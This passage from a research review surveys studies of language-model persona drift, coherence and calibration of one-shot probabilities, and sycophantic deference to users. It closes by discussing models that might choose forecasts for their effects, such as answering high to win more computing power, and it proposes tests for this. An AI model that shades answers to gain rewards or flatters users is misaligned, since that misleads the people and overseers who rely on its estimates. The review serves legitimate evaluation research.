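Earlier replies can also do harm. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method of simplifying data, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in view, it wrote correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged similar carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The most common type was sticking to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In 27 replies, GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim it had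 made before, a later form of the snowballing seen in 2023.

Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the new replies. This rules out length alone as the cause. But a model can't carry over a false fact from a reply that has been replaced, so a drop in flags was almost guaranteed. The researchers also selected replies that had gone wrong once, and they don't report how many would have gone wrong again with the original history.

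Mathematics problems give a cleaner test because the answers are right or wrong. Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), divided word problems into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Models did much worse than when they saw the whole problem at once, often because they guessed missing details and tried to answer too early. Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some cases, a detail the model had invented persisted for several turns and led to the wrong answer.

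One reply suggests that GPT-5.2 treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own. After the researchers filled those turns with unrelated text, it apologized that something had gone wrong in "my earlier replies". In a separate experiment, Claude models usually disowned a single inserted word, but the researchers had asked them directly whether they meant it.

### Does a persona settle or drift?

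Without its earlier replies to read, a chatbot could answer with the same quality and accuracy but sound like a different character. If each sampled token commits the model a little further to a persona, the persona's traits should become steadier as the conversation gets longer.

When a model's output is fed back into it, the meaning of the text can stabilize or keep changing, depending on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a model repeatedly rewrite its own last output. The meaning settled when the model was told to paraphrase, but kept changing when it was told to negate.

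Some personas become clearer as the text continues. In *Point of Order* (2025), language models simulated speakers in public meetings, and the researchers checked how often a turn could be matched to the right speaker. For models fine-tuned on real speakers, later turns were often easier to match than earlier ones. The study attributes this to the growing transcript, which looked more and more like the training data. The models' reading of their own output therefore contributed to the effect, though the transcript also contained the agenda and other speakers' turns. Models given only a prompt describing the speaker changed more, and less predictably. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that most models can keep up an assigned persona's style over several turns, but are less good at answering from its point of view.

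Other personas drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that an earlier study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. No human user could have caused this drift, although the model also wrote the other side of the conversation.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift in models' internal activations. They recorded the activations of three open models acting as assistants and subtracted the average for many other roles, such as ghosts, bards and pirates. This gave them a direction in the activations that indicates how closely a model resembles its usual assistant persona. Another AI system then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional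 distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI.

The latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10 percent in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the persona's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before. This is evidence against the persona shifting gradually as the model reads its own replies. But the simulated user read those replies before writing each message, so a reply could still influence the persona by changing what the user said next.

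### A coding session as a test of character

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, came closer to an experiment, because they changed a model's history and then asked the model about itself. They took the record of a real 9,643-step programming session by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At twelve points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

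A model in a fresh chat might reply that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python and explain why. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they resembled the usual cautious assistant. For comparison, each model also answered after meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns.

Seventeen of 23 models from ten organizations scored at least .30 lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap was .83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and nearly zero for GPT-6.

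Several details suggest that the change didn't come from a persona gradually committing itself:

- It appeared early in the session and didn't grow steadily afterward.
- Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects.
- Coding agents periodically replace older text with a summary. Across 169 such replacements, the drift neither disappeared nor grew noticeably, although much of the agent's own wording had gone.

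Many models seem to become more direct after a long stretch of coding work, no matter who wrote it. A short reminder that the model is an AI without preferences brought back the usual answers in nearly every case, though the reminder more or less supplies the answer to a question about preferences.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was only .165, and the average change was positive under some of the five scoring models and negative under others. The study also treats persona as a manner of answering and didn't measure whether a model's aims had changed.

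### Traits that need no history

A trait that appears in the first reply can't depend on earlier replies. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories in which characters behaved in particular ways, and the assistant picked up behavior from the characters it most resembled. The researchers suspected that the assistant might only be matching the pattern of several assistant-like turns, so they moved the trigger for the behavior into the first message. The behavior still appeared, so the weights contained the trait, but it appeared less often than in longer conversations. This difference could mean that reading its own earlier replies strengthens the trait in a model, although the longer tests also differed in other ways.

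*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) assigned personas to language models, gave them a personality questionnaire, and then repeated it. Scores changed little if nothing had happened in between, and more if the persona had gone through a major life event. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average change was .051 without an event and .146 with one. The event mattered more than adding a written reflection on it, which increased the change in some models and reduced it in others.

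None of these persona studies measures a model's character or stated aims after deleting or replacing its earlier replies while keeping the user's messages fixed. That experiment would bear most directly on the disagreement between the views. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers and measured its arithmetic. Huang and colleagues removed past replies and measured the quality of the next one. Ding and colleagues measured something like character, but they replaced the whole session, including the user's side, and the replies in it came from a different model.

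The missing experiment could use the same model and the same user messages to sample two conversations, one in which the model happens to become bold and one in which it becomes cautious. Researchers would then swap the model's replies between the conversations, or blank them out, and ask the model what it is trying to achieve and how it would proceed. If its answers changed to match the swapped replies, reading its own output would be maintaining the character, whereas if they stayed the same, the character would come from the weights and the user's messages. A third version could attribute the replies to another assistant. A model that was only copying should still follow them, while one that drew conclusions about its own character should follow them less.

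## Are one-shot probabilities coherent and neutral?

The answer to a one-shot probability query comes from the same network that produces the persona. It may be an estimate of the facts, or only the probability that the usual persona would begin its reply with "Yes". An estimate of the facts should obey the rules of probability and shouldn't change to suit the person asking.

### Do the answers fit together?

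Within a single forward pass, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so "Yes" and "No" can't both get 0.8. But "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" are different texts that need separate passes. The arithmetic doesn't force the two answers to be consistent, so only training can make them consistent.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured how consistent such answers are with one another. Exactly one of three labels applied to each of its 160 items. In 100 items, the label recorded whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked in separate queries whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they recorded both the probability of "yes" as its first token and a probability that it wrote out. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns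 probabilities instead of text.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average amount by which P(A) + P(not A) misses 1 | .06 | .29 | .12 |
| Pairs with both answers below .5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both answers above .5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum over the three labels (should be 1) | 1.14 | .71 | 1.03 |

For "entailment", Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged .11 for the statement and .42 for its negation. Suppose a model gave exactly these probabilities for one item, and someone used them to price two bets, one on the statement and one on its negation, each paying $1 if it wins. A buyer of both bets would pay 53 cents and collect $1 whichever was true. A program that accepts labels with a probability above .5 would reject this label if it used the direct question (.11) but accept it if it used the negated one (1 − .42 = .58).

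*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a compromise price p from the two answers:

p / (1 − p) = √[ P(A) / (1 − P(A)) · (1 − P(not A)) / P(not A) ]

Here p is .29. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make .29 the right answer.

Misreading the word "not" doesn't explain Qwen's errors. Its first-token answers were also too low when Li and colleagues asked whether one of the other two labels applied, without using "not". The answers were no more coherent where the model was more confident. One reading of the network erred toward "no" and the other toward "yes", so part of the incoherence comes from how the researchers obtained the number. Jev did better on most checks, which suggests that training can help, but its errors were still about five times what random variation between repeated queries would produce.

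Conditional probabilities have to fit together too. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z)

In one item, X is the closure of a textile plant and z is whether a newspaper is careful with its facts. Based on the records in the prompt, the probability that the newspaper is careful is .258. The plant closes with probability .114 if the newspaper is careful and .374 if it isn't, so the overall probability of closure is .258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307. The models gave each figure in a separate conversation, and Potash compared their direct answer for the overall probability with the one their other answers implied.

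The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, 0.37 in log-odds, which is about 9 points for probabilities near one half. The models did worst when the prompt described the evidence only in words and X combined several linked claims. Haiku tended to give the combination a higher probability than its parts implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give it a lower one.

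GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, .26, but rewording the questions showed that the gaps had different causes. GLM's errors mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Gemini's errors more often kept the same direction, so they would remain in a system that combines many such answers, as LawZero's design does.

These models averaged between 400 and 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer. The results therefore show that models can be nearly coherent when no answer feeds into another, but they don't show that a single forward pass is enough for this.

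Whether a language model should be coherent at all is also debatable. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the training data are generally incoherent, and that it is unclear what would count as the model's degree of belief. This is a fair defense of a model that predicts text, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the plant will close, because the plant can't both close and stay open.

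### Confidence in a token and confidence in words

Calibration is a separate requirement from coherence. A model that gives rain and no rain a probability of .5 each every day is coherent, but it is badly calibrated if it rains on 80 percent of days. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences.

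In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could judge ready-made answers well but had more trouble with answers they had sampled. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer models before and after post-training. They used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence in all four options, right and wrong. These are the ECEs for the larger model in each family:

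| Model | Letter probability, before | Letter probability, after | P(True), after | Written percentage, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .06 | .11 | .11 | .41 |
| Qwen3 30B | .04 | .14 | .19 | .68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .10 | .25 | .32 | .68 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but less well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation. Next-token training penalizes misplaced confidence, so calibration should emerge wherever the model can predict the distribution of its answers. Reinforcement learning uses a different objective, and the theory does not predict calibration there.

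The details of the training method affect calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a minimal model by reinforcement learning to output one token for a probability between .01 and .99. With GRPO, a common method, the model came to output .99 for events with a true probability above one half and .01 for the rest. Two other methods, and GRPO without one of its normalization steps, gave well-calibrated predictions in further tests with language models.

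The results in the table favor token probabilities over written ones, contrary to the evidence that Wagner and Abend cite. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, help explain why studies disagree. They kept each model's answer and written confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. The average token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

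Changing the prompt also affected which answers scored highest. A right answer outscored a wrong one 57 percent of the time after the bare question and 76 percent of the time after the original prompt. Most of that difference came from the instructions in the prompt. Written confidence ranked the right answer higher 70 percent of the time, so which method looked better depended on the prompt used for scoring.

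Calibration also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found written confidence and token probability about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the expected calibration error was .56 for written confidence and .43 for token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models often write near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

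Token probabilities become much less useful once a model has reasoned in writing. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer and still gave it a probability extremely close to 1. After written reasoning, the probability reflects how clearly the text implies an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A useful single-token estimate has to be taken before the sampled text commits to an answer.

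### When the score and the written answer disagree

When a model has to reply with one letter, the highest-scoring letter is nearly always the one it writes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared the highest-scoring letter with the one the model wrote under greedy decoding. The two matched in at least 98.5 percent of cases, except for two pretrained models that sometimes wrote no letter at all.

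When a model can reply freely, its first token can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the letter of an option the model doesn't choose. A reply may also start with "I believe", which leaves little probability for any letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented what post-trained models wrote, and warned especially about sensitive questions that a model is likely to refuse. If the model would have refused, someone who reads only the letter probabilities would record an opinion it wouldn't have given.

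A model's scores for a short list of answers may not predict what it writes. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined facts that had changed, where models scored the outdated answer above the current one. Adding a date to the prompt made the current answer score higher than the outdated one in 61 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the models wrote freely, they gave the current answer in only 1 to 15 percent of cases. A model writing freely isn't limited to those two answers, so it can score the current answer above the outdated one and still write something else.

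Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, show that even a perfectly rational speaker's scores for writing an answer and for judging it should differ. Asked for an example of a noble gas, people say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are right. They relate the two scores by comparing requests for a right answer and for a wrong one:

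P(valid) / P(invalid) = r · P(answer | asked for a right one) / P(answer | asked for a wrong one)

The factor r is about 1 if an answer's popularity has the same effect whether the model is asked for a right answer or a wrong one. For example, a model might give "helium" a probability of .4 when asked for a noble gas and .02 when asked for a wrong example, and give "oganesson" .0004 and .00002. Both ratios are 20, so a consistent judge would give each answer a .95 probability of being correct. Training models to follow this relation brought their writing and judging closer together.

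Whether scoring or writing is more often right depends on the task. On every multiple-choice benchmark tested in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), picking the candidate answer with the highest probability did worse than letting the model write its answer. Writing lets a model work through intermediate steps and avoids the penalty that scoring gives to unusual phrasing.

In factual recall, though, a network can contain more than it writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a probe to judge answers from the network's activations. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although none of the 1,000 samples contained it. The probe also ranked answers better than token probabilities did, including P(True). This supports the view that the loop reveals only part of what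 the network contains, but an ordinary one-shot query also misses some of it.

### How users and personas shift a single answer

A user's opinion can change a score even when the model doesn't read its own output. Yao and colleagues put sentences such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and read the letter probabilities from one pass. They measured how much the sentence reduced the original answer's lead over the suggested one. Suppose the right answer starts at .6 and B at .1, and the user's sentence changes them to .4 and .3. The lead, measured as a log ratio, falls by 1.50, from ln(.6/.1) = 1.79 to ln(.4/.3) = 0.29, although the model's answer stays the same.

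In all five model families, the pretrained model already deferred to such claims, and more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Some of this may be reasonable, since professors are more often right. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's belief can count as evidence, and compares its effect with that of someone else's belief. But *Check My Work?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano generally gave an answer a higher probability when a student mentioned it, however implausible the answer had been, which is hard to justify as use of evidence.

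Pretrained models mostly kept their answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained version dropped it more often. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones, whereas someone weighing evidence would give up the firm ones less often. A one-shot query avoids this problem because there is no earlier answer to withdraw, but an opinion in the question can still influence the answer.

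The score a model gives an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked whether it was correct. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 favored its own visible answers. A simple remedy may be to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for a judgment.

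Personas can also shift the probabilities of a single token, before the model has written anything. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) added activation patterns for ready-made personas to two models and measured the log-odds of agreeing with the user's opinion at a single token position. These patterns worked about as well as one built specifically to control agreement.

The effect may not reach everything in the network. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical figures such as Darwin, who might assert that light travels through an invisible "aether". The paper used probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, with scores scaled so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only .05,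 and a more thorough form of character training raised them by .12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, by .28. A probe may therefore give a more neutral reading than "Yes" or "No" when a model is only playing a part, though this advantage may be smaller when training has changed the model's character.

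### Why training to act makes a model predict less well

*Predicting vs. Acting* explains some of these effects as a trade-off. It compares the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after training on human preferences. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better. After this training, the models did worse on all kinds of text, and fine-tuning them on that text didn't close the gap.

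The trained models were much better at predicting their own output, giving the most likely next token an average probability of nearly .9, compared with well below .7 for the original models. The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 percent of the trained model's answers to a prompt. The paper suggests that such recurring phrases act as an outline. Knowing what it will do later helps a system carry out a long task, but a system that predicts other people's writing has to remain uncertain about what they will write.

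Later work supports the basic result. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity rose by more than 4 for a chat version of Llama 7B and by nearly 3 for a post-trained OLMo 7B, though both became better at predicting conversational phrases. *Information Capacity* (2025) found that post-training also made newer models worse at predicting plain text.

The same happens when models predict what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), the pretrained model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison, and the gap grew with each generation of Qwen. However, *SimBench* (2025) found that post-trained models tend to be more accurate on questions where people largely agree. Pretrained models are more accurate where opinions vary.

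In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly wrote .70 and .30. Changing the sampling settings couldn't fix the answers, because the model had already put almost all its probability on one token.

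In the OLMo-2 family, this failure grew with every stage of post-training. On average, the pretrained model misplaced 24 percent of the probability, rising to 32 percent after instruction tuning and 44 percent after the last round of reinforcement learning. A post-trained model's token probabilities therefore often show which answer the model will give rather than how common that answer is in the world. For questions about frequencies, asking the model to write an estimate can work better, even though written confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

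### Biased answers and answers chosen for their effects

All these errors could be plain bias. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, for example, Gemma 2 27B had a 93 percent bias toward option A, regardless of which opinion was listed there. A system that chose its answers for their effects would be more dangerous, because its errors would all push toward the same outcome.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes can reward such choices. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that the best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate when forecasts influence events. Suppose publishing a forecast p gives an event a probability of .1 + .8p, and the penalty is the squared error. The only accurate forecast is .5, with an expected penalty of .25. A forecast of 1 raises the event's probability to .9, and a forecast of 0 lowers it to .1, each with an expected penalty of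 .10. A system that searched for the lowest expected penalty would therefore publish 1 or 0.

A network trained on a fixed set of text doesn't face this incentive directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways the behavior could still arise. For example, a network might learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test in which researchers ask a model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They ask once after saying they will try to do whatever it says, and again after saying they will ignore the answer. If the model favors simple, predictable experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing answers that are easy to make true.

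This test has a weakness, because an honest predictor's answer could change too. What people will do really does depend on whether they follow the prediction. A cleaner version would ask about something already settled, such as whether last year's inspection of a bridge found corrosion, and vary only the consequences. Researchers could say that a high answer will get the system more computing power, and then that a low answer will:

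| How the answer changes | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| It has the same error in both cases | A fixed bias |
| It rises in both cases | A bias triggered by the mention of computing power |
| It rises when a high answer is rewarded and falls when a low one is | A choice based on effects |

Even the last pattern might only show that a pretrained model is imitating a power-hungry AI from fiction, so researchers would have to repeat the test with different rewards and without mentioning an AI. The opposite result wouldn't be conclusive either, since a system that recognized the test could answer honestly until it was over.

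The reversal matters, for example, when a model agrees with users. Training may have rewarded agreement because it pleased people, but the network could have learned only to agree. If a user says they would be pleased to be proved wrong, a model with that habit would still agree, while a model seeking approval would start to disagree.

Coherence checks can't replace this experiment, because answers chosen to mislead could still obey every rule of probability. The studies of coherence, calibration and user influence described here didn't reverse the consequences of an answer, so they show that one-shot probabilities are often biased, but not that any model chose them for their effects.
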